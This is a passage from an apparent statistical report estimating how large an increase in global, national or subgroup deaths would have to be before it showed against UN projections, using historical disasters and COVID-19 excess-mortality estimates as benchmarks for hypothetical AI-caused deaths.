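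A rough calculation indicates the size of this problem. If progress of all kinds lowers death rates by 1% a year at every age, rates in 2039 will be about 12% lower than in 2026. Without that progress, the population that the UN projects for 2039 would have about 11 million more deaths that year. (The true difference would be smaller, because some of that population would have died before 2039.) If AI supplies a tenth of the progress, the UN's figure for 2039 already includes about a million fewer deaths because of AI.

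If AI also killed a million people that year, its net effect would be zero, but total deaths would exceed the UN's projection by a million.

AI could also help reduce death rates much faster than the UN assumes. At high life expectancies, the UN's projected gain levels off at about 1.25 years per decade. This pace is based on the highest recorded ages at death among women, which have risen at about that rate in countries such as Sweden and Norway since around 1970. A treatment that slowed ageing could raise life expectancy faster than this, and deaths would then fall well below the projection. The UN also publishes a scenario in which death rates stay at their 2024 level. Comparing it with the medium projection shows how much the medium projection depends on falling death rates, but not how much of that fall depends on AI.

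### A range for the baseline error

For a year without a global crisis, a reasonable allowance for baseline error is 2% in either direction for 2030 and 4% for 2039:

| Year | Medium projection | Allowance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 67.8 million | ±2%, or 1.4 million | 66.5–69.2 million |
| 2039 | 78.7 million | ±4%, or 3.1 million | 75.6–81.9 million |

The allowances of 2% for 2030 and 4% for 2039 are judgements, not calculated probability ranges. The 2% is based on the 1.8% difference between the 2019 and 2024 editions. The allowance for 2039 has to be larger because that year is fifteen years after the 2024 edition, while 2030 is only six years after it. An error of 2% after six years would become 5% after fifteen if errors grow in proportion to time, but only about 3% if they grow with the square root of time, as the sum of independent random changes does. Four per cent lies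 between the two and is close to the 3% that the recent revision to life expectancy suggests.

The allowance assumes that the analyst corrects for any revision of past deaths, and it excludes the crises described above. A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021 would add about 11.5 million deaths in 2030 or 13 million in 2039. If the central estimate of deaths from the aid cuts is right and those deaths are spread evenly across the years, the cuts alone would push deaths in 2030 above the top of the range.

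Adding up several years does not remove this kind of error. If the UN has overestimated how quickly death rates will fall, its projection will probably be too low every year from 2034 on. An average error of 3% over the 2030s would come to about 22 million deaths.

Analysts can reduce the error by updating the baseline. In 2038 they will be able to project deaths in 2039 from much more recent data, which leaves less time for deaths to depart from the trend. But, as with air pollution, a newer baseline includes part of any harm that has built up gradually, so that part is not counted as excess deaths.

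## Measuring the ordinary variation in annual deaths

Even a perfect projection of the trend would miss each year's total by some amount, because deaths scatter around any trend. Pure chance sets a lower limit on the scatter. Suppose each person's death were independent of everyone else's. The standard deviation of the total would then be roughly the square root of the expected number:

| Expected deaths | Standard deviation from chance alone | As a share of deaths |
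|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.3% |
| 62 million | 7,900 | 0.013% |

The standard deviation of 7,900 deaths is little more than an hour's worth of deaths worldwide. If chance were the only source of variation, the imagined AI disaster of 100,000 deaths would equal almost 13 standard deviations, and anyone with accurate counts would detect it.

### Why real deaths scatter more

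Deaths are not independent, because a severe influenza season, a heatwave or a cold winter raises the risk for millions of people at once, and a war can raise it for a whole country. Changes in reporting, such as an unnoticed improvement in registration, have a similar effect on the statistics.

Statisticians call scatter beyond the level of pure chance overdispersion. A simple formula separates the two parts:

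Variance = M + (M × s)²

Here M is the expected number of deaths, and s is the typical percentage by which shared causes move everyone's risk up or down in a year. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The invented country expects 100,000 deaths with a standard deviation of 1,000, so its variance is 1,000,000. Chance accounts for 100,000 of that and shared causes account for the other 900,000, which makes s about 0.95%.

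Chance matters less in larger populations. With 62 million deaths and an assumed s of 0.1%, shared causes alone would give a standard deviation of 62,000, and adding chance would raise it only to 62,500. Some shared variation cancels out worldwide, because a bad influenza season in one region can coincide with a mild one elsewhere.

Disasters are also part of an ordinary year. The UN Population Division lists deaths from conflict in 3,630 country-years between 1950 and 2023, an average of about 49 countries a year. It lists floods in about 33 countries a year and epidemics other than AIDS and COVID-19 in about 27. The trend already includes a typical number of these deaths, so they add to the scatter only in years with unusually many or few.

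### Comparing each year with its neighbours

The UN's annual series, which Statistics Times reproduces, allows a rough measurement of the scatter before the pandemic. For each year from 1991 to 2018:

Gap = deaths in that year − average of the deaths in the year before and the year after

The UN estimates that 54,794,788 people died in 2012, for example. The average of the totals for 2011 (54,581,439) and 2013 (55,092,621) is 54,837,030, so the gap for 2012 is −42,242. Comparing each year with the average of the years on either side removes any steady growth in deaths. The years 1990 and 2019 are used only in the averages for adjacent years.

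These are all 28 gaps, in thousands of deaths:

| Year | Gap | Year | Gap | Year | Gap | Year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | +70 | 1998 | +46 | 2005 | +156 | 2012 | −42 |
| 1992 | −188 | 1999 | +137 | 2006 | −118 | 2013 | −77 |
| 1993 | −274 | 2000 | −67 | 2007 | −224 | 2014 | −154 |
| 1994 | +811 | 2001 | −68 | 2008 | +221 | 2015 | +155 |
| 1995 | −264 | 2002 | +3 | 2009 | −5 | 2016 | −182 |
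| 1996 | −8 | 2003 | +104 | 2010 | −83 | 2017 | +297 |
| 1997 | −200 | 2004 | −46 | 2011 | +50 | 2018 | −171 |

In 16 of the 28 years, the gap was more than 100,000 in one direction or the other, so an extra 100,000 deaths would not have made a year look unusual.

The typical gap, calculated as the square root of the average of all 28 squared gaps, is 214,000. But 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, accounts for half of the sum of the squares, and it also makes 1993 and 1995 look low because it is a neighbour of both. Leaving out those three years lowers the typical gap to 138,000.

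The typical gap is larger than the standard deviation of annual deaths because the neighbouring years also vary. If each year varies independently with standard deviation σ, the variance of the gap is σ² + σ²/4 + σ²/4, or 1.5σ². Dividing the typical gap of 138,000 by the square root of 1.5 gives a standard deviation of about 113,000 deaths, or 0.21% of the annual total. This is about 15 times the standard deviation that chance alone would produce.

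### Which disasters show in the world total

The same comparison can be made for years with known disasters. The last column gives the range of death tolls that historians, governments and relief agencies commonly cite.

| Year | Gap in the UN series | Disaster | Usual estimates of the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–61 | +16.4 million over three years | Famine in China | 15–45 million |
| 1965 | +0.88 million | Mass killings in Indonesia, 1965–66 | 500,000–1 million |
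| 1971 | +1.42 million | Bangladesh's war of independence | 300,000–3 million |
| 1976 | +0.31 million | Tangshan earthquake, China | 242,000 (official) |
| 1994 | +0.81 million | Genocide in Rwanda | 500,000–1 million |
| 2004 | −0.05 million | Indian Ocean tsunami | About 227,000 |
| 2008 | +0.22 million | Cyclone Nargis in Myanmar and the Sichuan earthquake in China | About 225,000 together |
| 2010 | −0.08 million | Haiti earthquake | About 100,000–316,000 |

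The disasters that killed half a million people or more all stand out, but only some of those that killed around 200,000 do. The gaps can't settle a dispute about a death toll, because the UN adds many crisis deaths to its series from outside estimates.

For China's famine, the comparison has to span three years. The UN estimates 155.3 million deaths worldwide from 1959 through 1961. Three years at the average of 1958 and 1962 would have had 138.9 million, so the excess was 16.4 million. The Chinese government's death figures give 14.3 million by the same method. Both results are near the bottom of the historians' range, partly because the famine also killed people in 1958 and 1962, which raises the baseline. The UN also appears to use a low toll, judging by its crisis data, which contain only 20.6 million famine deaths for the whole world since 1950.

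A disaster of this size is visible in life expectancy figures without a statistical test. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) puts the fall in world life expectancy between 1958 and 1960 at around 3.8 years. Life expectancy in China was 33.4 years in 1960 and 51.0 in 1962, according to FRED's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for China*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes.

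The killings in Indonesia are also clear in national data. Life expectancy at birth fell from 49.4 years in 1964 to 42.8 in 1965, then rose to 48.4 in 1966 (FRED, *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for Indonesia*).

Comparing each year's deaths with the average of the adjacent years misses the Bhola cyclone, which killed perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 people in what is now Bangladesh in November 1970. Deaths in 1970 were 0.44 million below the average for 1969 and 1971, because the war pushed deaths so high in 1971. Using a straight line from 1969 to 1972 avoids this problem. Deaths were 0.36 million above that line in 1970 and 1.60 million above it in 1971.

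### Why the tsunami and the Haiti earthquake do not show

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed about 227,000 people, but the UN's death total for 2004 is 46,000 below the average of 2003 and 2005. If the series includes the full toll, deaths from all other causes were about 270,000 below that average.

Disasters in the neighbouring years explain some of the difference. A heatwave in Europe killed about 70,000 people in 2003, and an earthquake in Kashmir killed more than 70,000 in 2005. Together they raise the two-year average by about 70,000. The other 200,000 is probably ordinary variation, some of which may have come from India. The country's sample registration system, which tracks births and deaths in selected areas, recorded 7.5 deaths per 1,000 people in 2004, compared with 8.0 in 2003 and 7.6 in 2005. In a population of 1.1 billion, that is over 300,000 fewer deaths than the average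 for 2003 and 2005, although the UN's smoothing may have removed part of the dip.

Haiti's 2010 earthquake likewise shows up in national data but not in the world total, where 2010 looks slightly better than a typical year. *Haiti Social*, from the commercial data provider CEIC, gives a life expectancy of 46.0 years in 2010, the lowest in its 1990 to 2021 series, which has a median of 60.0.

The two disasters of 2008 killed about as many people as the tsunami, and that year's gap of 221,000 almost exactly matches their combined toll. The match is partly luck. China's life expectancy in 2008 was 0.22 years below the average of 2007 and 2009. If one year of life expectancy corresponds to 10% of annual deaths, the rough rule from the pandemic, China alone had about 200,000 extra deaths, more than twice the toll of the Sichuan earthquake. Other countries must therefore have had fewer deaths than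 usual.

### A rise without a disaster

According to the UN, 57,572,254 people died worldwide in 2017, 297,000 more than the average of 2016 and 2018. Only 1994 had a larger positive gap in the period, and the 2017 gap is larger than the death tolls of the tsunami and of the 2008 disasters. Yet no known disaster in 2017 killed close to that many people.

The rise seems to come mainly from China. Life expectancy there usually grew by about a quarter of a year annually in the 2010s, but in FRED's data it barely changed between 2016 (77.21 years) and 2017 (77.24), then jumped to 77.71 in 2018. The 2017 figure is 0.23 years below the average of 2016 and 2018, which by the same rough rule corresponds to about 230,000 extra deaths, or three-quarters of the world's gap.

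It is doubtful whether those people died in 2017. China's official figures are 9.77 million deaths in 2016, 9.86 million in 2017 and 9.93 million in 2018, so 2017 was only 10,000 above the average of the years before and after it. The rise may therefore come from how international statisticians estimated China's death rates. But if a new technology had come into wide use that year, an analyst looking only at the world total could easily have blamed it for 300,000 deaths.

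### How far to trust the measurement

The UN series is smoother than actual deaths because the UN Population Division models death rates in about half of all countries and averages them over several years in many others. A three-year average spreads one year's extra deaths evenly over that year and its two neighbours, leaving no gap in that year. If the scatter is random, such an average shrinks the typical gap by 73%. Errors can instead add variation, as China's figures for 2017 may illustrate, but the true variation is probably larger than 0.21%.

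Comparing neighbouring years also misses anything that changes slowly. AIDS killed about 2 million people a year at its peak in the mid-2000s, more than the gap in 1971, but that toll had built up over two decades, so none of the gaps around the peak stands out. If deaths caused by AI grew by 100,000 every year, they would add nothing to the gaps, because each year's AI toll would be exactly halfway between those of the years before and after.

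Deaths in consecutive years are also not independent. Some influences, such as a long war or a recession, last for several years and move neighbouring totals in the same direction, so the gaps between those totals understate the ordinary variation. Other influences make the gaps overstate it. After a severe winter, for instance, deaths may be unusually low the next year because some of the frailest people have already died.

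One way to check for lasting influences is to compare each year with more distant years. From 1993 to 2016, deaths in a given year typically differed by 239,000 from the average of two years, one three years earlier and the other three years later. This calculation excludes 1994, as well as 1997, because 1994 is one of its comparison years. The gap implies a standard deviation of about 195,000, or 0.36% of deaths. Some of the increase comes from changes in the trend, since deaths began to grow faster after 2013, and an analyst might prefer to count those changes as baseline error.

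For the earlier period from 1973 to 1990, with no years left out, the gaps between adjacent years imply a standard deviation of about 172,000 deaths, which is also 0.36% of annual deaths at the time.

### A range for the 2030s

A reasonable range for the world's ordinary variation is 0.2% to 0.4% of annual deaths, with 0.3% as a single working figure. The lower end comes from the adjacent-year gaps since 1991 and the upper end from the other two calculations, rounded up slightly to allow for smoothing. Applied to the UN's medium projection, these percentages give the following standard deviations:

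| Year | Low (0.2%) | Working figure (0.3%) | High (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 140,000 | 200,000 | 270,000 |
| 2035 | 150,000 | 220,000 | 290,000 |
| 2039 | 160,000 | 240,000 | 310,000 |

The 0.3% figure is a judgement. The table assumes that variation will grow in proportion to total deaths, and it excludes crises as large as the Rwandan genocide. If the 0.3% figure is right and variation follows a bell curve, deaths in an uneventful 2030 would have a 95% chance of falling within about 400,000 of the trend.

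## Calculating the smallest increase that would show

Even if AI killed nobody in 2030, the number of deaths could easily differ from the UN's projection by half a million. Deaths scatter around their trend, and the projected trend may itself be wrong. The minimum detectable increment has to allow for both:

Minimum detectable increment = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(ordinary variation² + baseline error²)

Ordinary variation and baseline error are both expressed as standard deviations, in deaths. The result is the number of added deaths that an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting with a test that gives a false alarm in 5% of years.

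### Where the formula comes from

The square root combines two independent errors, which sometimes cancel, so the typical combined error is smaller than their sum. If ordinary variation were 3,000 deaths and baseline error 4,000, the combined error would be √(3,000² + 4,000²) = 5,000 deaths.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the centre, half above and half below. The analyst raises an alarm when deaths are that far from the baseline in either direction. This is a two-sided test, which makes sense here because AI could lower the number of deaths as well as raise it.

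The 0.84 sets the statistical power. An effect of exactly 1.96 standard deviations would be detected only half the time. Adding another 0.84 standard deviations raises the chance of detection to 80%, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

The formula gives a minimum of 2,800 deaths for the invented country, where the standard deviation is 1,000 deaths and the baseline has no error. The health ministry's minimum was 3,000 because it set its alarm at two full standard deviations and wanted 84% power.

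The multiplier depends on the chosen error rates. An analyst who tested only for a rise, and still accepted false alarms in 5% of years, could use 2.49 instead of 2.80. Limiting false alarms to 1% of years, with 90% power, would require 3.86.

### Results for 2030 and 2039

The simplest case is a perfect projection, which leaves ordinary variation as the only source of error. Assume a variation of 0.3 million deaths, slightly above the top of the 140,000 to 270,000 range for 2030:

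2.80 × 0.3 million = 0.84 million deaths

That is 1.2% of the 67.8 million deaths the UN projects for the year. The working figure of 0.2 million would give about 0.57 million.

Now assume that the baseline error has a standard deviation of 1%, or 0.68 million deaths:

2.80 × √(0.30² + 0.68²) = 2.80 × 0.74 = 2.1 million deaths

AI would then have to add about 3% to the world's deaths before an analyst could count on noticing. By 2039 the UN's 2024 projection will be fifteen years old, so a larger baseline error is appropriate. With 2%, or 1.57 million deaths, the result is:

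2.80 × √(0.30² + 1.57²) = 2.80 × 1.60 = 4.5 million deaths

The errors of 1% and 2% are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. They are half the allowances of 2% and 4% suggested earlier for those years, which is reasonable if the true error has about a 95% chance of falling within the allowance. The answer depends heavily on them:

| Assumed baseline error | Smallest detectable increase in 2030 | Smallest detectable increase in 2039 |
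|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 million (1.2% of deaths) | 0.84 million (1.1%) |
| 0.5% | 1.3 million (1.9%) | 1.4 million (1.8%) |
| 1% | 2.1 million (3.1%) | 2.4 million (3.0%) |
| 2% | 3.9 million (5.7%) | 4.5 million (5.7%) |
| 4% | 7.6 million (11%) | 8.9 million (11%) |

Every row assumes an ordinary variation of 0.3 million. Changing that number affects the minimum much less than changing the baseline error does. In the 2030 example with a 1% baseline error, halving the ordinary variation lowers the minimum only from 2.1 to 1.9 million, while halving the baseline error lowers it to 1.3 million. The formula squares the two before adding them, so the larger one mostly determines the result.

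The minimum is not a cliff edge. With the same assumptions for 2030, the chance of an alarm rises gradually with the net effect of AI:

| Net deaths added by AI in 2030 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 100,000 | 5.2% |
| 1 million | 27% |
| 2 million | 77% |
| 3 million | 98% |

The hypothetical disaster of 100,000 deaths would barely raise the chance of an alarm. Even if the total for 2030 matched the projection exactly, an analyst could not rule out a net effect of up to about 1.5 million deaths.

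Msemburi and colleagues cite estimates that the 1957 influenza pandemic killed 0.04% of the world's population, the 1968 pandemic 0.03%, and the 2009 pandemic 0.005%. In the UN's projected population for 2030, those rates would mean about 3.4 million, 2.6 million and 430,000 deaths. An analyst would probably detect a repeat of 1957 or 1968 if the deaths fell within one year, but not a repeat of 2009. The 2009 pandemic killed about 340,000 people at that rate, yet total deaths that year in the UN's annual series were 5,000 below the average of the years on either side.

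The formula also assumes a year without a crisis. If the central estimate of deaths from the American aid cuts is right, those cuts alone would push total deaths past the detection threshold more often than not.

### A sudden event

An analyst can find a sudden event without relying on a projection from 2024. If AI causes a disaster in 2035 and deaths return to normal in 2036, the analyst can compare 2035 with the average of 2034 and 2036. This removes most of the baseline error, because a projection that is 3% too low in 2035 is probably about 3% too low in the adjacent years.

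What remains is the scatter in all three years, which is √1.5, or 1.22, times the scatter in one year. With an ordinary variation of 0.3 million, the minimum is:

2.80 × 1.22 × 0.3 million = 1.0 million deaths

With the working figure of 0.22 million for 2035, the smallest increase in deaths that would show is 0.75 million. It would be 3.2 million if the analyst instead used the old projection with an assumed baseline error of 1.5%.

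These results fit the UN's series fairly well, since the Rwandan genocide stands out there and the Indian Ocean tsunami does not.

However, the analyst has to wait for the 2036 figures, and the method works poorly if the harm continues. Suppose AI begins killing a million people a year in 2035 and does not stop. The extra deaths in 2036 raise the average used as the baseline for 2035, so the apparent excess in 2035 is only half a million. From 2036 on, the apparent excess is zero, because the years on either side include the same million extra deaths.

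### A slow rise

Suppose instead, for illustration, that AI causes 100,000 deaths in 2030, 200,000 in 2031, and so on up to 1 million in 2039. The total for the decade is 5.5 million, close to the population of Finland, but only 0.75% of the 731.7 million deaths that the UN projects for those years.

The worst year is 2039, when AI adds 1.3% to the world's deaths. With a baseline error of 2%, the chance of an alarm that year is about 10%, only twice what it would be if AI killed nobody.

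The rise would also look like an ordinary forecasting mistake. Under the UN's projection, deaths grow by an average of 1.67% a year from 2030 to 2039, or 1.80% with the AI deaths added. A demographer could attribute the difference to slightly slower medical progress, with death rates falling by just under 0.9% a year instead of 1%. As a rough rule, one year of life expectancy corresponds to 10% of annual deaths, so the effect in 2039 is equivalent to overestimating life expectancy by about a month and a half. The UN lowered its life expectancy projection for 2050 by more than twice that much between its last two editions.

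A test for slow changes would measure the slope of the trend rather than look at single years. If ordinary variation were the only error, a straight line fitted to the differences between observed and projected deaths from 2030 to 2039 could detect, with the usual 80% power, excess deaths that grew by 92,000 each year. That would be just enough to detect the AI-caused deaths in this example. But the analyst would also have to know how quickly deaths would have grown without AI. The UN projects that annual deaths will grow by about 1.2 million each year, so an error of only 8% in that growth could produce the same slope or conceal it.

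Using a newer baseline makes the forecast more accurate, but it creates a different problem. In the simplest case of a formula in *Advanced Mathematical Variants for Estimating Excess Mortality* (2026), the forecast error grows with the square root of the number of years ahead. If the error were 0.4% at one year, it would be 1.0% at six years and 1.5% at fifteen.

An analyst who waited until 2038 to project deaths in 2039 could therefore reduce the smallest detectable increase from 4.5 million to about 1.2 million. But the trend up to 2038 would already include AI-caused deaths and their steady growth, so extending it would predict almost all of the million that occur in 2039. The newer baseline would make a sudden increase in 2039 easier to detect, but it would be nearly useless for detecting this gradual one.

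Statistical offices have already had to consider when a lasting cause of death becomes part of normal mortality. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Excess mortality methodology* explains that the bureau's analyses for 2020 to 2023 defined expected deaths as those that would have occurred without a pandemic. Because COVID-19 has persisted, the bureau has since adopted a new research question and a new method, and it advises caution when comparing the old and new estimates. If statisticians made a similar change after several years of AI-caused deaths, the measured excess could shrink even if AI caused as many deaths as before.

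### Why more years do not correct a biased baseline

Random scatter averages out over time. A bad influenza season raises deaths in one year and a mild one lowers them in another, so the average over ten years is usually closer to the trend than a single year is. If the years are independent, averaging over n years divides the standard deviation by √n. But averaging does not correct a biased baseline, so one that is 1% too low every year is still 1% too low after ten years.

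The following table shows the smallest detectable increase in average annual deaths. It assumes an ordinary variation of 0.3 million and a projected average of 73.2 million deaths a year in the 2030s. The last column also assumes a baseline error that is the same percentage every year and has a standard deviation of 1%.

| Years of data | With scatter alone | With scatter and a lasting baseline error |
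|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 million a year | 2.2 million a year |
| 4 | 0.42 million a year | 2.1 million a year |
| 10 | 0.27 million a year | 2.1 million a year |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 million a year |

In the slow-rise example, AI kills an average of 550,000 people a year, or 5.5 million over the decade. If scatter were the only problem, ten years of data would easily reveal those deaths. With the lasting baseline error included, the smallest detectable toll for the decade is about 21 million, almost four times the toll in the example. A 1% error in the baseline amounts to 7.3 million deaths over the ten years, enough to create a false excess of that size if the baseline is too low, or to hide all the AI-caused deaths if it is too high.

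The figures in the scatter column are somewhat too low, because a war or recession can affect several years in a row. Correcting for that would raise the minimum for ten years of scatter but would hardly change the last column.

Longer records can still improve the baseline if they include mortality unaffected by AI. Extra decades of data from before 2020 might help an analyst estimate how quickly death rates normally fall. *Advanced Mathematical Variants for Estimating Excess Mortality* argues that the five years from 2015 to 2019, which many COVID-19 studies used, may be too short to capture long-term trends. Adding years from the 2030s can't solve this problem, because AI may have affected mortality in all of them.

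### How clearly COVID-19 stands out

The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful test of the formula because researchers know roughly when it began, what caused it and which countries it reached. WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, including 10.4 million in 2021 and 3.3 million in 2023. Deaths in 2021 were 17.9% higher than expected, which implies about 58 million expected deaths that year.

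With an ordinary variation of 0.3 million and an assumed baseline error of 1%, the smallest detectable increase for 2021 is 1.8 million deaths. The estimated excess is more than five times that. Even if the baseline error were 4%, the smallest detectable increase would be 6.6 million, and the pandemic would still be detectable.

The result for 2023 is less clear, because a projection from data up to 2019 was four years old. If its error was 1%, the minimum is again about 1.8 million, well below the excess of 3.3 million. If its error was 2%, the minimum is also about 3.3 million, which puts the excess at the limit of what an analyst could expect to detect, even though everyone knew that a deadly new virus was circulating.

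### How far the estimates disagree

Estimates should be compared over the same period. WHO's earlier estimate for 2020 and 2021 was 14.9 million excess deaths, as reported in Gavi's *Global health progress has stagnated, putting countless lives at risk, WHO warns*, and the version Msemburi and colleagues published was 14.8 million. WHO's 2026 estimates imply about 14.0 million for the same two years, with about 3.6 million in 2020, when deaths were 6.2% above expected, and 10.4 million in 2021.

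The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the University of Washington group that leads the GBD study, first estimated a much higher toll. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, 2022) put it at 18.2 million for the two years. The paper also cites an estimate of 18.0 million from The Economist, which used a machine-learning model. IHME later lowered its figure to 15.9 million in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*.

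For a longer period, the World Socialist Web Site (2024) reported that The Economist's running total had reached 28.5 million in January 2024.

| Period | Estimate | Excess deaths | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Msemburi and colleagues for WHO | 14.8 million | 13.2–16.6 million |
| 2020–2021 | WHO, 2026 | About 14.0 million (calculated from annual figures) | |
| 2020–2021 | Wang and colleagues for IHME | 18.2 million | 17.1–19.6 million |
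| 2020–2021 | The Economist | 18.0 million | 12.9–21.0 million |
| 2020–2023 | WHO, 2026 | 22.1 million | 20.6–23.6 million |
| 2020 to January 2024 | The Economist | 28.5 million | |

For 2020 and 2021, the highest estimate is 4.2 million above the lowest, or 2.1 million a year. For the longer period, The Economist's total is 6.4 million above WHO's, and a few extra weeks in January 2024 can explain very little of the difference.

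The intervals from Msemburi and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues do not overlap, and IHME's revised figure is below its entire original interval. The researchers could estimate how much their results might vary within a given model, but not how much a different model or better data might change them.

### What produces the spread

Missing data are probably the biggest reason. Msemburi and colleagues had national monthly death counts covering at least part of the pandemic for only 100 of WHO's 194 member states, including 6 of 47 in the African region. For countries without usable counts, they predicted deaths from data such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that were positive, temperature, and past rates of heart disease. Wang and colleagues used counts from 74 countries and territories and from many smaller areas. Their model had 15 predictors, including the share of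 people with antibodies to the virus.

Some of the differences for individual countries are also large:

| Country | Msemburi and colleagues, 2020–2021 | Wang and colleagues, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4.74 million (3.31–6.45) | 4.07 million (3.71–4.36) |
| United States | 0.93 million (0.89–0.98) | 1.13 million (1.08–1.18) |
| Russia | 1.07 million (1.05–1.10) | 1.07 million (1.06–1.08) |
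| Indonesia | 1.03 million (0.75–1.29) | 0.74 million (0.59–0.96) |

For India, both groups had to work with data from a minority of the states and territories, and the interval from Msemburi and colleagues is more than 3 million deaths wide. IHME's figure for India is lower than WHO's, so India does not explain IHME's higher total. Across these four countries, IHME's estimates total about 0.8 million fewer deaths than WHO's. IHME's estimate for the rest of the world, which includes most of the countries without death counts, is therefore about 4.1 million higher.

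Sierra Leone shows how little a model can establish in such a country. WHO estimates 7,900 excess deaths there in 2020 and 2021, with an interval from 480 to 15,700. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* estimates 6,900 among people aged 30 and over from 2020 to 2022, with a range from 1,500 to 15,000. The two central estimates are close, but either could be wrong by a factor of four or more.

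The United States registers deaths well, so missing counts cannot explain why its two intervals do not overlap. Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. Msemburi and colleagues generally fitted their expected deaths to 2015–2019. Wang and colleagues combined six models, most of them using data back to 2010 where available, and gave more weight to those that best predicted deaths in a test period. They also left out the most recent weeks, because American death counts take about 20 weeks to become nearly complete.

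The best-documented baseline error is the false dip in 2019 that inflated WHO's first estimate for Germany. Correcting it lowered the two-year excess by 73,000, to 122,000. Germany has a little under a million deaths in a normal year, so the correction changed expected deaths by almost 4%. Sweden's baseline had a similar error in the opposite direction, and correcting it raised the estimate from 11,300 to 13,400. Both corrected figures lie outside the original 95% intervals, which were 161,000 to 229,000 for Germany and 9,900 to 12,700 for Sweden.

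Jon Wakefield, the statistician who led the modelling, said his team realised almost straight away that there was a problem with the estimate, according to the University of Washington. An expert quoted by Germany's Science Media Center said that various people had recognised the errors and that Wakefield promptly admitted and corrected them. They could check Germany's expected deaths against good records and common sense, but a 4% error in a country without death registration might go unnoticed for years. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* warns that the historical data needed to calculate expected deaths are often incomplete too.

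The number of excess deaths in Germany remained uncertain even after the correction. WHO's revised total implies an average excess of roughly 6% over 2020 and 2021. *An update on excess mortality* (De Nicola and Kauermann, 2022) found a preliminary excess of only about 2.3% for 2021, using a baseline that accounts for changes in the population's age structure. Germany has a growing number of very old people, so a method that misses part of this growth will predict too few deaths.

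Researchers also disagree about which deaths belong in the baseline. Wang and colleagues excluded several weeks of summer 2020 in western Europe, when a heatwave pushed up deaths while reported COVID-19 deaths were very low. Reviewers of *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* objected that its baseline included the usual winter influenza deaths. Influenza largely disappeared during the pandemic, so in their view the baseline was too high and the estimate of excess deaths too low.

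The objection is right if the aim is to count the people the virus killed. If the aim is to measure the pandemic's net effect, the missing influenza deaths should offset some of the COVID-19 deaths, as they do in The Economist's *The pandemic's true death toll*. The same choice would arise if AI prevented road deaths while causing deaths elsewhere.

Revising the baseline does not always change the excess. The estimates by Msemburi and colleagues imply about 56.6 million expected deaths in 2021, while WHO's 2026 figures imply about 58.1 million. The excess is 10.4 million in both because the estimate of actual deaths rose by a similar amount.

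### What this means for an effect of 1 to 3 million deaths

If AI caused 1 million deaths a year, the effect would be smaller than the disagreement among estimates of excess deaths during COVID-19, which was about 2 million a year for 2020 and 2021. Some models might therefore estimate an excess and others none. Three million deaths a year would be above the smallest detectable increase calculated for 2030, 2.1 million, but below the 4.5 million calculated for 2039.

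The later years of the pandemic show how uncertain an effect of that size can be. In May 2023, The Economist's *Our model suggests that global deaths remain 5% above pre-covid forecasts* put the excess at about 3 million deaths a year, with a confidence interval from near zero to the levels of mid-2020. WHO's 2026 estimate for 2023 is close to that central figure, with a much narrower interval of 2.5 to 4.1 million. The WHO estimate used more data but came about three years later. Given the problems with earlier intervals, it would be unwise to treat this one as the full range of possible error.

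The Economist also found that governments had attributed only 16% of the estimated excess deaths over the previous year to COVID-19, down from 37% in 2021. Some of the remaining deaths were probably from undiagnosed COVID-19, and others may have resulted from strained hospitals or from diseases that went untreated earlier in the pandemic. It was not possible to tell from the totals how many deaths each of these causes explained.

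An AI effect of the same size would probably be harder to measure. Where nobody counted total deaths, the COVID-19 models could still estimate the virus's toll from test results, antibody surveys and reported COVID-19 deaths. No comparable test shows whether AI contributed to someone's death, so a model would have little data to use in the countries with the poorest death registration.

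## Looking at single countries, age groups and causes

Suppose AI causes 5,000 deaths in one year. About that many people die worldwide every 40 minutes, so no test of the global total could detect them. But if all 5,000 were Americans aged 15 to 24, deaths in that group would rise by 18%. Such a group is a stratum, a subset of the population or of the causes of death that analysts examine separately. A stratum has fewer background deaths than the global total, so the same number of AI-caused deaths raises its count by a larger percentage.

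The table compares five groups. The minimum detectable increment is 2.80 standard deviations, as before, and assumes a baseline without error.

| Group | Annual deaths | Ordinary variation | Minimum detectable increment | 5,000 deaths, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2026 | 63.6 million | 190,000 (0.3%) | 530,000 | 0.03 |
| United States, all causes, 2025 | 3.09 million | 18,000 (0.6%) | 50,000 | 0.3 |
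| United States, road deaths, 2025 | 36,640 | 860 (2.3%) | 2,400 | 5.8 |
| United States, ages 15–24, 2025 | 27,750 | 560 (2%, assumed) | 1,600 | 9 |
| Invented county of 500,000 people | 4,500 | 110 (2.5%, assumed) | 310 | 45 |

The American totals for all causes and for ages 15 to 24 come from Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*. The variation for all causes comes from official counts for 2010 to 2019, when a year's deaths typically differed by about 19,000 from the average of the years before and after. The difference was similar in 2024, which had about 20,000 fewer deaths than the average of 2023 and 2025. The National Center for Health Statistics (2026) counted 18,298 fewer deaths in 2024 than in 2023.

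The road figures come from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), by NHTSA, the American road safety agency. From 2015 to 2024, a year's road deaths typically differed by about 1,050 from the average of the year before and the year after, which implies a standard deviation of about 860. The 2% for young people is an assumption, set close to the figure for road deaths because injuries cause most deaths at these ages. For the county, the assumption is that shared causes move everyone's risk by 2% a year and chance adds the rest of the variation.

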